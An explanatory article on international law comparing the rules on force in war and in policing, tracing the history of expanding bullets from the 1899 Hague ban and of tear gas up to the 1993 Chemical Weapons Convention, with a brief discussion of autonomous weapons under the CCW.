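# Weapons banned in war but permitted for policing, and what this means for rules on autonomous weapons

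## Two sets of rules for the use of force

A police officer in New York may lawfully fire an expanding bullet, which flattens or opens up when it enters the body, at a gunman who is about to kill someone. A soldier who fires the same bullet at an enemy in battle breaks a ban that states first agreed in 1899. Police around the world also use tear gas on crowds, but armies may not use it as a weapon against enemy troops. These are the only two kinds of weapon that police use and that international law explicitly prohibits in combat, according to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

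States may use some weapons on their own citizens that they may not use on an enemy army because two bodies of international law govern force. International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight and what weapons they may use, and it applies only during armed conflict. Human rights law governs how states treat people at all times. It supplies most of the rules on force in law enforcement, which means keeping order and preventing crime, whether police, soldiers or other state agents do the work. It also continues to apply in war, and the UN Human Rights Committee wrote in *General comment No. 36* (2018) that states may not suspend the right to life even in armed conflict. A state at war must therefore follow both sets of rules, which differ greatly on when its agents may kill.

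### Force against an enemy

Gaggioli (2013) compared the two sets of rules in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps to develop IHL. Twenty-two lawyers and practitioners used the comparison as their starting point when they met in January 2012 to debate hard cases.

In the conduct of hostilities, meaning the fighting between the parties to a conflict, the law presumes that attacking the enemy's forces is necessary. A combatant is a lawful target because he belongs to those forces. Soldiers may shoot him while he eats, sleeps or walks away from the front, and they need not show that he threatened anyone. He gains protection once he is *hors de combat*, meaning that he has surrendered, been captured or been put out of the fight by wounds. Soldiers may not attack civilians, except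 while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality in international humanitarian law (IHL) concerns harm to civilians. A commander must not launch an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage it is likely to cause would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" expected from it. Some civilian deaths can therefore be lawful, and the death of the target is not part of the calculation. The duty of precaution also protects civilians. The parties must take constant care to spare them, but owe no similar care to the soldiers they are attacking.

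The ICRC holds that soldiers should not kill an enemy when they could clearly capture him at no extra risk to themselves. The experts it consulted disagreed sharply about this limit, and even on the ICRC's reading, the starting presumption is that soldiers may kill.

### Force against a suspect

The standard text for policing is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), 26 principles that a UN crime congress adopted in Havana and the General Assembly welcomed later that year. They are not a treaty, but they are widely accepted as authoritative statements of the law, according to the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014).

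In policing, an officer must establish that force is necessary. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only if other means fail or hold no promise of working. They may fire at a person only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only in self-defence or to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents such a danger. Heyns reads "imminent" as a matter of seconds, not hours. Intentional killing is allowed only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

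Proportionality also means something different in policing. An officer must weigh the threat a person poses against the harm that force would do to that same person and any bystanders. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder of increasing force, with proportionality determining how high an officer may climb. For example, shooting may be the only way to stop a fleeing thief who endangers nobody. It may therefore be "necessary" in the ordinary sense, but it is out of proportion to a theft, so the police must let him go.

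Precaution in policing means planning so that nobody has to use force. Governments should train officers and give them shields, protective vests and a range of weapons, so that they have alternatives to guns. The European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to the planning of an operation in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a case Heyns relies on. Soldiers had killed a group of terrorists who they honestly but mistakenly believed were about to set off a bomb. The judges found no violation in the soldiers' decision to shoot, but they found one in how the authorities had controlled and organised the operation.

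Police have two further duties with no close equivalent in battle. Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time for the person to heed it, unless this would put someone at risk or would plainly be pointless. Afterwards, they must get medical help to the injured and report the incident. Independent authorities must be able to review it, the victim's family must have access to a judicial process, and governments must punish abusive force as a crime. Officers who obey a manifestly unlawful order to shoot cannot use the order as a defence if they had a reasonable chance to refuse.

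### How to tell which rules apply

IHL applies only to armed conflict. Between states the threshold is low, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough, according to the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2015). Inside one country, the fighting must involve at least one organised armed group and reach a certain intensity. Riots and scattered violence do not meet these conditions, so law enforcement rules govern them even if the government sends in the army.

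Once a conflict exists, the task being carried out determines which rules apply. Gaggioli records that some experts at the 2012 meeting suggested a simpler test, with one set of rules for the military and another for the police, but most rejected it. Police officers sometimes join in the fighting, and soldiers disperse crowds, arrest criminals and keep public order in territory they occupy. The United Nations principles include military personnel in their definition of law enforcement officials in countries where the military exercises police powers.

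Soldiers may face both tasks at once. If fighters are shooting from among rioting civilians, the ICRC suggests applying both sets of rules in parallel, with soldiers allowed to use lethal force as a first resort against the fighters but required to escalate force gradually against the rioters, even those who pose a threat. If soldiers cannot tell fighters from rioters, it may be better to treat the whole situation as law enforcement. Similarly, the ICRC says that soldiers who are unsure of the status of a stranger approaching a checkpoint must presume that he is protected against attack and escalate force gradually.

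### The same man under both sets of rules

Suppose a man belongs to a rebel group fighting his government in a civil war. The army learns that he is asleep at home with his family, in a district the government controls, with a rifle beside the bed.

If the rules on the conduct of hostilities apply, his membership of the group is enough to establish necessity. The soldiers may attack without waking or warning him. They must choose a time and a weapon with his wife and children in mind, and an attack that would cause them excessive harm is unlawful. They do not have to weigh his own life, though in the ICRC's view they should take him alive if that clearly adds no risk. They may not use expanding bullets, or tear gas to drive him out.

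In peacetime, the same man with the same rifle might be in the same bed, but wanted for armed robbery. The police must plan to arrest him, perhaps by waiting until he leaves the house alone. They should call on him to come out. If lesser means fail, they may use tear gas, but with great care, because it can kill in an enclosed space. If he aims the rifle at an officer, the officer may shoot him, and may use an expanding bullet. The officer may not shoot him if he drops the rifle and climbs out of a window, posing no danger to anyone. Any death or injury must go into a report that outsiders can examine.

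Experts have disagreed about the wartime half of this example. When Gaggioli put a nearly identical case to the 2012 meeting, a small majority applied the rules on hostilities. They argued that IHL is the law written specially for war, and that if soldiers could attack a fighter only when he posed a threat, he would in effect become a civilian. The minority answered that nearly every other fact pointed to policing, since he was alone and asleep and the army could capture him. They would have applied the rules on hostilities if he had been sleeping in a rebel camp.

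Some human rights bodies have leaned towards the minority's approach. In *Gül v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court called the force that Turkish officials had used against a member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party at his home "grossly disproportionate", since he had not attacked them. The case is a weaker precedent than it seems because Turkey denied that there was an armed conflict on its territory, which may have shaped the Court's reasoning. The choice of rules determines both whether soldiers must try to arrest a man and which ammunition they may use. For this reason, some lawyers would permit expanding bullets in a wartime hostage rescue.

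### Why war has weapon bans and policing mostly does not

The difference between the two tests largely explains the bans. A soldier in battle may kill an enemy without justifying the individual shot, and nobody has to weigh the enemy's suffering, so a rule about the weapon itself is one of the few protections a combatant has against needlessly cruel wounds. The principle behind such rules goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states reasoned that the only legitimate military aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough for this, and that weapons which uselessly aggravate their suffering exceed that aim. The ICRC also argued in *The Use of Weapons and Equipment in Law Enforcement Operations* (2020) that an unusually damaging bullet would injure far more people in war, where firearms are used every day, than in policing, where they are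 an exceptional measure.

A police officer, by contrast, has to justify each use of force, taking the suspect's injuries into account. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* presents the much stricter conditions on shooting as compensation for the lack of a ban on the bullet.

Critics object to the arrangement for opposite reasons. The International Court of Justice said in 1949 that elementary considerations of humanity are "even more exacting in peace than in war", and campaigners have made the same argument against police use of expanding bullets and tear gas. In 1965, by contrast, Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, the American secretaries of state and defence, defended the use of irritant gases in Vietnam by saying that police forces everywhere used them.

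The compensation argument answers both in principle, but it depends on police forces working under the strict rules, and many do not. Heyns examined the legislation of 146 countries and found that many laws left out necessity, proportionality or both. Some let officers kill to protect property. One let police use lethal weapons to stop demonstrators from crossing a barrier. Law enforcement officials killed an estimated 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, some lawfully and some not.

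The ICRC notes that no international standards exist for judging whether a particular weapon is lawful in policing, although governments should prohibit firearms and ammunition that cause "unwarranted injury". It considers fully automatic fire, grenades and other explosive weapons unfit for use against people in police work, and rules out devices such as spiked batons altogether. It bases these conclusions on the general rules on force, and each government still has to test and restrict its own equipment.

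### Treaties on weapons, and weapons that act alone

Two treaties contain much of the modern law on particular weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons but lets states keep toxic chemicals for law enforcement, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. It bans riot control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray, only as a "method of warfare". The irritant or disabling effects of these agents pass soon after exposure ends. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. The convention's scope is tied to armed conflict.

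The CCW is also where states discuss autonomous weapon systems. These are weapons that, once someone activates them, select targets and apply force without further human action. A remotely piloted armed drone does not meet this definition, because a person on the ground still chooses whom to strike and when. As Heyns (2017) described it, nobody decides on the spot to fire an autonomous weapon, and the force comes later and in a different place from the activation.

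States first put autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda for May 2014. That spring Heyns urged the UN Human Rights Council to keep them on its agenda too. He warned that they might spread beyond armed conflict and that neither a disarmament forum nor a human rights forum could deal with them properly alone.

Autonomous weapons are a particular problem for the compensation argument. The rules on police conduct assume an officer who can see that a threat is imminent, warn the person, watch whether the warning works, and answer for the result. If a machine applies the force, it is unclear who performs those duties at that moment. Private security firms add a further difficulty, because human rights law directly binds states and applies to companies mainly through national law.

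Since 2024, an expert group under the CCW has been drafting elements of an instrument on autonomous weapon systems. If states adopt rules that apply only in armed conflict, could a police force or a security company lawfully target people with a system that is banned in war, and would the rules on police conduct be enough to control its use?

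## Expanding bullets, banned in war in 1899 and later issued to police

In the 1890s British soldiers on India's north-west frontier complained that their new rifle, the Lee-Metford, did not stop attackers. Its slim .303-inch bullet had a hard metal jacket over a lead core, and often passed straight through a man, leaving a fairly clean wound. The ammunition factory at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, cut away the jacket at the bullet's tip so that the soft lead flattened on impact and pushed the flesh aside. Hunters had used bullets of this kind on big game since the 1870s. British factories made later versions of the cartridge that also expanded, and these became known as dum-dums too. British troops used expanding bullets in Sudan in 1898.

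### The vote at The Hague

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the 1899 peace conference to slow the arms race. His programme did not mention expanding bullets, but the Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the subject. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, attributes this to public anger over the wounds in Sudan and to national interest. Few armies apart from Britain's used the bullets, so a ban required little change from other governments. The delegates did not ban the fully jacketed rifle bullets of other armies, some of which caused wounds just as severe.

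The medical evidence for a ban was weak. Paul von Bruns, a professor at Tübingen, had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and reported terrible damage, and the surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch appealed to the delegates to ban them. British critics answered that von Bruns had tested German soft-nosed hunting bullets, not the dum-dum. Esmarch's appeal also allowed that such bullets were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians". Sir John Ardagh, for Britain, defended them as necessary against "savage races", whom he said ordinary bullets did not stop. The Russian delegate Arthur Raffalovich replied that this was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

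Captain William Crozier of the United States made a different objection. He said nobody had shown that the dum-dum was needlessly cruel, and someone might one day invent a bullet that expanded evenly without causing needless cruelty. He wanted the ban to depend on the wounds bullets inflicted, not on how they were built.

The conference rejected his approach. On 21 July 1899 it voted for the ban by 22 to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining. In the *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily*, the parties promised not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard envelope does not fully cover the core or has cuts in it.

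The promise applied only in wars between the parties, and it lapsed if a state outside the Declaration joined the fighting. It would therefore not have covered the campaigns in India and Sudan that had prompted it, and it did not apply to policing.

Britain went back to fully jacketed bullets for the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 and joined the Declaration on 30 August 1907 (UK government, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). The ban is now also part of customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow it as law. According to *Rule 77* of the ICRC's study of customary law, it applies in wars both between and within states. Only 34 states had formally joined the Declaration by the end of the twentieth century, but compliance has been unusually good. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*,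 knew of allegations that armies had broken it but of no proven case.

### What the bullet does in the body

A moving bullet carries kinetic energy, which depends on its mass and its speed:

E = ½mv²

Here E is the energy in joules, m the mass in kilograms and v the speed in metres per second. A bullet of 8 grams travelling at 350 metres per second carries ½ × 0.008 × 350², or 490 joules. Because the formula squares the speed, the same bullet at 700 metres per second would carry four times as much, 1,960 joules. Rifle bullets carry much more energy than pistol bullets because they travel much faster.

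The energy a bullet carries limits the harm it can do, but the harm depends mostly on how much of that energy the body absorbs. Tissue that slows a bullet absorbs the energy the bullet loses and moves violently outward from its path. This opens a large hole, which surgeons call the temporary cavity, for a few milliseconds before it closes to leave a narrower permanent one. The stretching and compression destroy tissue well beyond the permanent cavity, and the liver is especially vulnerable. The damage is greatest when the bullet stops inside the body, because the body then absorbs all of its energy.

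The original .303 bullet kept its shape and transferred about 20% of its energy to the body it passed through, while the dum-dum mushroomed, slowed sharply and transferred about 80%. The dum-dum left the barrel with 3,136 joules, so at close range it could transfer about 2,500 joules to a man's body, compared with about 630 for a jacketed bullet with the same starting energy.

### Why police use them

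By the 1970s police forces across the United States had begun to doubt the traditional .38 Special, a round-nosed lead bullet, and were moving to faster bullets of different shapes, according to the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice. In September 1973 a federal standards laboratory hired the US Army's ballistics researchers to compare what police handgun bullets did to the people they hit. Expanding bullets later became common. Samuel Longuet, a Belgian legal researcher, names the New York police, the Swiss cantonal forces and the French national police among their users in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*.

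One defence of this practice is that police mostly carry pistols and submachine guns, which fire bullets with less energy than those from military rifles. The common 9 mm pistol bullet leaves the barrel with 490 joules. Even if it expands, stops in the body and transfers all of its energy there, it delivers less than the jacketed .303 bullet that British troops found too mild. Coupland and Loye wrote that, with surgical care, about 12% of people with a 500-joule wound to the abdomen die, compared with more than 50%, and possibly closer to 90%, for a 3,000-joule wound.

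Robin Coupland had also studied the ICRC's own surgical records, from hospitals with competent staff whose patients often arrived hours after being shot. When a bullet transferred less than 1,100 joules to the abdomen, fewer than 20% of patients died. At 1,400 joules 60% died, and at 1,500 joules 80%. Most modern assault rifles fire bullets that leave the barrel with more than 1,400 joules, so an expanding version could transfer that much energy at close range, which a 9 mm pistol bullet cannot do.

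In Longuet's view, expanding pistol bullets break the letter of the 1899 text but respect its spirit, because they cannot cause the wounds that the delegates wanted to prevent. He considers this the most convincing way to reconcile police practice with the ban.

The figures support a narrower conclusion than that, because they compare pistols with rifles, not expanding pistol bullets with ordinary ones. The ICRC is clear that an expanding pistol bullet makes a larger wound and damages more tissue than an ordinary one. Someone the police shoot with an expanding bullet is therefore worse off than if they had used an ordinary one, though much better off than a soldier hit by a dum-dum. Surgical records also leave out anyone who died before reaching a surgeon.

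The other defence is that a bullet that stops in the person it hits does not go on to hit a bystander behind him. Police also want a gunman to stop shooting at once, but a bullet's shape does not guarantee that. According to a U.S. Department of Justice paper on handgun wounds, bullets incapacitate people by damaging the central nervous system or by causing lethal blood loss, and the blood loss takes time.

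The argument that expanding bullets protect bystanders is older than the ban. British writers in the 1890s called the dum-dum the more merciful bullet because it injured one man, while a jacketed bullet might pass through two or three. American military lawyers now make a similar point about Iraq and Afghanistan. If this argument justifies police use of expanding bullets in crowded streets, it should justify military use there too.

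Longuet answers that the law of war does not let an army spare civilians by inflicting worse wounds on enemy soldiers. The International Court of Justice named the protection of civilians and the ban on unnecessary suffering as two "cardinal" principles, and it did not rank one above the other. The bystander defence therefore cannot explain by itself why police may use the bullet and soldiers may not. It also needs the compensation argument, with its strict conditions on shooting.

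### The police sniper

On 26 March 2000, Ewald K. was barricaded in his flat in Switzerland with a gun and had seriously wounded a policeman. A police sniper killed him with an expanding bullet fired from a military rifle.

The energy argument does not apply to that shot. According to the ICRC, an expanding bullet from a 7.62 mm military rifle deposits more than six times as much energy in the body as an expanding 9 mm pistol bullet. The delegates of 1899 had this kind of wound in mind. Longuet accepts that his energy argument holds only for standard police handguns.

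The argument that expanding bullets protect bystanders is stronger for police snipers than for officers with pistols. A jacketed rifle bullet has enough energy to pass through a body and then a thin wall, and snipers are often called to blocks of flats or hostage scenes. The strict conditions also suit a sniper better than a patrol officer, because a sniper usually has time, a clear view, a commander and a negotiator in contact with the gunman. A sniper who fires is shooting to kill. Once the law has accepted that a man must be killed at that instant, the size of his wound matters less than whether the shot works and where the bullet ends up.

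But this reasoning holds only if the decision to fire is right. If a sniper shoots the wrong person, or someone who has just put down his gun, that person suffers a battlefield wound from a bullet that no soldier may lawfully use in war, and has almost no chance of surviving. A pistol's limits give a suspect some protection whatever the officer decides, but with a rifle the only protection is the rules on when police may shoot.

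### Rescuing hostages in wartime

Soldiers sometimes want expanding bullets for the same reasons police snipers do. Suppose gunmen hold civilians in a building during a civil war, and an army unit plans to storm it. If the gunmen are ordinary criminals with no link to the conflict, police rules govern the rescue even though soldiers carry it out, so the soldiers may use expanding bullets.

The difficult case is a hostage rescue in which the gunmen belong to the enemy. Both the rules on hostilities and police rules could then apply, and they contradict each other on expanding bullets. Lawyers deal with such conflicts through the maxim *lex specialis*, under which the rule more specifically suited to the situation prevails. Longuet, following the legal scholar Nils Melzer, compares the purposes of the two sets of rules. The rules on hostilities limit operations that seek a military advantage,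 while police rules govern the killing of one person to save another. The purpose of a hostage rescue is to save the hostages, so he concludes that police rules should apply.

He also argues that police rules fit the decision a commander faces in a hostage rescue. Under the rules on hostilities, the commander weighs the military gain from disabling the gunmen against the hostages who may die in the assault. Those rules leave out the hostages who will die without an assault, because they never oblige an army to attack. Under human rights law, the state has a duty to protect people from being killed by others, so the commander must also weigh the deaths that waiting would cause.

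The soldiers pay for the bullet with their freedom to shoot, since they may then fire on the gunmen only when police officers could.

Longuet's reading is a scholar's proposal, and its weakness is that it depends on an operation's purpose. Armies describe many operations as protecting civilians, and his reasoning could in principle cover all of them. He recognizes this danger and would allow expanding bullets only in planned operations to protect civilians in imminent danger, where commanders know which rules will apply before the soldiers are armed. He would not give the bullets to a soldier on occupation duty, who may have to defend civilians from a criminal in the morning and himself from resistance fighters in the afternoon. Having that soldier carry two kinds of ammunition and switch between them depending on which law applies would invite mistakes. The ICRC likewise says that authorities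 must keep police ammunition out of the fighting, particularly where the same forces do both policing and combat.

### The American argument from police practice

The United States never joined the 1899 Declaration, yet for many years the Army's law school taught its lawyers that hollow-point bullets were unlawful in combat. In June 2015 the Defense Department took the opposite position in its *Law of War Manual*. According to the manual, the law of war prohibits expanding bullets only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury", which is close to what Crozier had asked for at The Hague.

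*The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets*, a 2015 Just Security article that welcomed the change, gives the manual's three reasons for allowing expanding bullets. First, the Declaration binds only its parties, and the United States is not one of them. Second, a 2013 Defense Department review found that the ban was not customary law either. Third, expanding bullets as made today are not inherently inhumane. To support this last point, the manual cites their wide use by law enforcement agencies, which it takes as evidence that states do not regard them as needlessly cruel.

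The argument has some force against anyone who defends police use on the grounds that pistols have low energy. A 9 mm expanding bullet makes the same wound whether a policeman or a soldier fires it, so if police use respects the spirit of the 1899 ban, military use of the same bullet must too. Longuet himself accepts that some expanding bullets do not cause superfluous injury. The American position also had a practical side, since the Army was then choosing a new service pistol and had announced that it would consider expanding ammunition for it.

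The argument fails for rifles. Police mostly fire pistol ammunition, so their practice is no evidence about a rifle bullet with six times the energy. A government that lets its police use expanding bullets, under the stricter rules that apply to police, has also expressed no view on giving them to an army in battle. Longuet replies that the ban on high-energy expanding bullets is still law, whatever one thinks of their use in pistols.

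Just Security makes a better argument for the manual's position than the one from police practice. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan reported that jacketed bullets passed "through and through" their targets, failed to put them out of action and endangered civilians behind them. The law of war requires attackers to consider civilians when choosing weapons, which in a crowded city may favour a bullet that stops in the target. This argument is serious, and the 1899 text does not address it because the delegates considered only the wounded soldier.

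Crozier's idea of judging a bullet by its wound also has supporters on the other side of the argument. Some jacketed bullets tumble inside the body and cause wounds like those of a dum-dum, so Coupland and Loye concluded that keeping to the strict wording of 1899 does not always achieve its purpose. In the 1990s Switzerland proposed a new protocol to the CCW that would have banned bullets that, fired from 25 metres or more, transfer over 20 joules per centimetre to the body during the first 15 centimetres. Longuet considers a ban of this type the best solution for the future, but it has not become law. A 9 mm police bullet could have exceeded the Swiss limit, since it carries more than the 300 joules allowed over the 15 centimetres.

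### A war crime with an exception for policing

The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use expanding bullets in a war between states. The wording of this crime is taken from the 1899 Declaration. In June 2010 the member states agreed by consensus to extend the crime to wars within a state (International Criminal Court, *Resolutions and Declarations adopted by the Review Conference*, 2010).

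Extending the crime to internal conflicts raised the worry that it would cover ordinary policing, because a government fighting rebels usually also has police who carry hollow-point bullets. The crime requires that the shooting took place in the context of an armed conflict and was associated with it. In the preamble, the states recorded that this requirement confirms "the exclusion from the Court's jurisdiction of law enforcement situations". A policeman who shoots a bank robber in a country at civil war therefore does not commit this crime.

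The resolution narrows the crime further. Under its preamble, a person commits it only if he uses the bullets to "uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect". The formal list of elements, which helps judges apply the crime, sets a slightly lower standard, requiring only that he was aware the bullets would have that effect. Under either version, a soldier can break the ban on expanding bullets without committing a war crime.

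The American manual relies on this and cites the Statute as evidence that there is no general ban. However, criminal courts commonly punish only part of what the law forbids, and in the same resolution the member states called the use of these bullets a serious violation of the laws and customs of war. The narrow definition matters more for the hostage rescue. An assault on rebel hostage-takers is hard to separate from the armed conflict, so the law enforcement exception might not protect the soldiers. But a soldier who chose the bullet to keep it from passing through a gunman into a hostage would still have a good defence, because he did not uselessly aggravate anyone's suffering.

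The 2010 amendment also binds only the member states that accept it. The Court may not try the new crime if the accused is a national of a member state that has not accepted the amendment, or if the shooting happened on such a state's territory.

### Where practice stands

Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, notes that the law on bullets in war still rests largely on two nineteenth-century texts. These are the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, and the 1899 Declaration. The 1899 text still applies to present wars, and the Dutch Treaty Database, its official record, lists both Russia and Ukraine.

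Armies still disagree about expanding bullets much as they did in 1899, although Britain has changed sides. Chas finds that Britain, Canada and Australia all reject expanding bullets in combat in their current military manuals, while the United States does not. The Department of Defense has revised its manual three times since 2015, most recently in 2023, when it mainly rewrote the guidance on deciding whether a person or object is a lawful target.

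No treaty bans expanding bullets for police, so each government decides which bullets its officers carry. Switzerland has taken very different positions on their use in war and in policing. Its delegates raised the issue of dum-dum bullets at The Hague, and its diplomats later tried to update the ban. At home, plans to give expanding bullets to the police caused controversy in 2001, and Amnesty International was campaigning against them in 2006. By 2010 the Swiss authorities had approved them.

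## Tear gas from the First World War to the 1993 treaty

Police had tear gas before armies did. Before the First World War, French police faced better-armed gangs who barricaded themselves in buildings and shot until their ammunition ran out. According to Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020), the police wanted a less bloody way to get them out, so they experimented with irritant chemicals. The French army adopted the idea and fired tear gas rifle grenades at German troops in August 1914. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Gas Warfare* describes the grenades as "extremely ineffective".

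Tear gas is a fine powder or mist that makes the eyes burn and water and makes breathing painful. Both sides in the First World War used it on and off until the spring of 1915, when Germany released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium and armies turned to deadlier gases. Over the whole war they used an estimated 12,000 tonnes of irritants, about a tenth of all the gas they released. The Hague conference of 1899, which banned expanding bullets, had also adopted a declaration against shells that spread "asphyxiating or deleterious" gases, but the declaration did not prevent the gas war.

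After the armistice, the manufacturers needed new customers and found them in American police forces, according to the magazine Distillations. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was struggling to survive in peacetime, helped create the market. It told industrialists that tear gas was a humane way to break a strike, because the police might otherwise shoot the strikers.

### The dispute over "other gases"

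At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee from five powers concluded that governments could ban gas attacks on cities but not on enemy troops. The American delegation's advisers disagreed and wanted to prohibit all use of gas in war, "whether toxic or nontoxic" (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, turned their opinion into a draft, and the conference adopted a treaty banning the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". The treaty never came into force because France objected to its rules on submarines.

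The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 at a conference on the arms trade, reused this wording. It banned the use of gas but let states make and store it. The parties bound themselves only towards one another, so a state could answer gas with gas, and could gas insurgents or the people of a colony without breaking the Protocol. The ban covered only "use in war", so it did not apply to the police.

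Whether the Protocol covered tear gas depended on the word "other". In English, "other gases" seems to include every kind. The equally authentic French text uses *similaires* ("similar"), which on a narrow reading covers only gases that can kill, as the asphyxiating and poisonous ones do. Americans who wanted to exclude tear gas relied on this difference in the 1920s and again in the 1970s. According to Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020), former members of the Chemical Warfare Service promoted tear gas for police in the late 1920s partly to defeat American ratification of the Protocol. If people came to see tear gas as an ordinary police tool, it would be harder to call gas barbaric in war.

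Other governments took the wide reading, that the Protocol prohibited tear gas in war. Britain set out this view in a memorandum it circulated on 18 November 1930, and six days later the foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, repeated it in Parliament (Hansard, 1930). At a meeting in Geneva that December, eleven governments agreed with Britain, including France, Italy, Japan, China and the Soviet Union. The United States asked for further study. These statements did not fully settle the matter. In February 1931 a British minister told Parliament that governments had been advised to study the Protocol's "ambiguity" (Hansard, 1931).

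At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–33, the committee on chemical weapons found that it could not treat tear gas separately from other gases in wartime, but recommended letting states produce it for the police. The American delegate, Mr Wilson, accepted the wartime ban and said his government would find it hard to give up tear gas for "local police purposes". *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period* (1969), a memorandum on these talks, suggests that states would probably have adopted the ban if the conference as a whole had succeeded. The idea of combining a wartime ban with a police exception is therefore at least sixty years older than the 1993 treaty that adopted it.

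### Dosage and the safety margin

The harm a gas does depends on how much of it a person takes in. Toxicologists measure this as a dosage, which is the concentration of the chemical in the air multiplied by the time a person spends breathing it:

Dosage = C × t

Here C is the concentration in milligrams per cubic metre and t is the time in minutes. Someone who breathes 10 milligrams per cubic metre for one minute receives the same dosage as someone who breathes 1 milligram per cubic metre for ten minutes, and the formula assumes that both are affected equally.

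A chemical's incapacitating dosage is the one at which half the people exposed can no longer carry on with what they were doing, and its lethal dosage is the one at which half of them die. The safety margin is the lethal dosage divided by the incapacitating one. In *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, Longuet cites estimates for CS, now one of the most common tear gases, of 0.1 to 10 for the incapacitating dosage and 25,000 to 60,000 for the lethal one. The least favourable of these figures give a margin of 25,000 ÷ 10, or 2,500. The same calculation gives about 210 for CN, an older tear gas. The margin for the nerve agent sarin is only 2, so an army that tried only to disable people with it would kill many of them.

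In the open air, a margin of 2,500 is usually very safe. But the lethal figure is the dosage that kills half of those exposed, so some people, especially the very young and the sick, may die at much lower dosages. The margin also applies only if the gas can thin out and people can leave.

### Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam used CS to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers. Both terms of the formula, concentration and time, rise in a closed space, because the gas cannot disperse and people who cannot find a way out go on breathing it. The soldiers rarely knew how large an underground system was, so they guessed how much gas to use. Wil Verwey, a legal scholar who studied the question in the 1970s, calculated that the dosage could become lethal within a minute or two. Alje Vennema, a doctor working in Vietnam, once treated between twenty and thirty people who had breathed high concentrations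 of CS some hours earlier, and half of them died, their lungs filled with fluid.

The Americans also put CS into artillery shells and bombs, which released far more of it than a police grenade. People close to the impact could receive a lethal dosage before they could escape, even outdoors. American forces also used adamsite, a vomiting agent from the First World War that police had given up because it was too dangerous. American instructions were not to use it "in an operation where deaths were not acceptable".

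In March 1965 Rusk and McNamara defended the use of these gases by saying that police everywhere used them. They were wrong about adamsite. Police did use CS, but the comparison was misleading because no police force fired it from howitzers. Whether a tear gas disables or kills depends on the dosage, and the armed forces were delivering it in ways that could raise the dosage enormously.

Supporters of the policy also argued that gas was kinder than the alternatives. In April 1965, *Time* magazine reasoned that a gas with temporary effects was more humane than napalm. At a 1992 hearing of the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, published as *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues*, the chairman was still asking whether it was not better to be disabled than killed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against chemical weapons, replied that soldiers ordered to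 take a position will use every weapon they are allowed. He said that armies since the First World War had consistently used gas to make their rifles more effective, not to replace them.

An American military study supports him. It reported in 1973 that commanders had expected CS to prevent civilian deaths where civilians were mixed with the enemy, but that "this has not been the case".

### The four American exceptions

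In 1969, after widespread anger over Vietnam, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2603A, which interpreted the Geneva Protocol as covering tear gas. The United States had signed the Protocol in 1925 but never ratified it. The administration sent it to the Senate in August 1970, taking the view that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The foreign relations committee objected to this interpretation and held the Protocol back for more than four years.

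A compromise broke the deadlock. The administration kept its legal opinion but gave up most of the practice. On 8 April 1975 President Gerald Ford signed Executive Order 11850, which promised that American forces would not be the first to use tear gas or similar agents in a war, apart from "defensive military modes to save lives". It gave four examples of uses that remained open:

- controlling riots in areas under direct American military control, including riots by prisoners of war;
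- situations in which the enemy uses civilians to mask or screen an attack, and gas could reduce or avoid civilian casualties;
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas;
- protecting convoys behind the combat zone from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups.

The president must approve any such use in advance. Fred Iklé, the official who presented the policy to the Senate, said troops could no longer use tear gas against an enemy in bunkers, caves or tunnels, to support an assault on a built-up area, or to suppress gunfire around a helicopter landing zone. This ruled out many of the ways they had used it in Vietnam. Meselson found in 1992 that the armed forces had very rarely used the four exceptions in the previous seventeen years.

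### How the exception entered the treaty

States had discussed a complete ban on chemical weapons since 1961 and formally negotiated one from 1983, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. They disagreed about the use of tear gas in war, but not about its use by police. The draft permitted chemicals for "domestic law enforcement and riot control purposes", and Meselson told the Senate that every negotiating state agreed with this.

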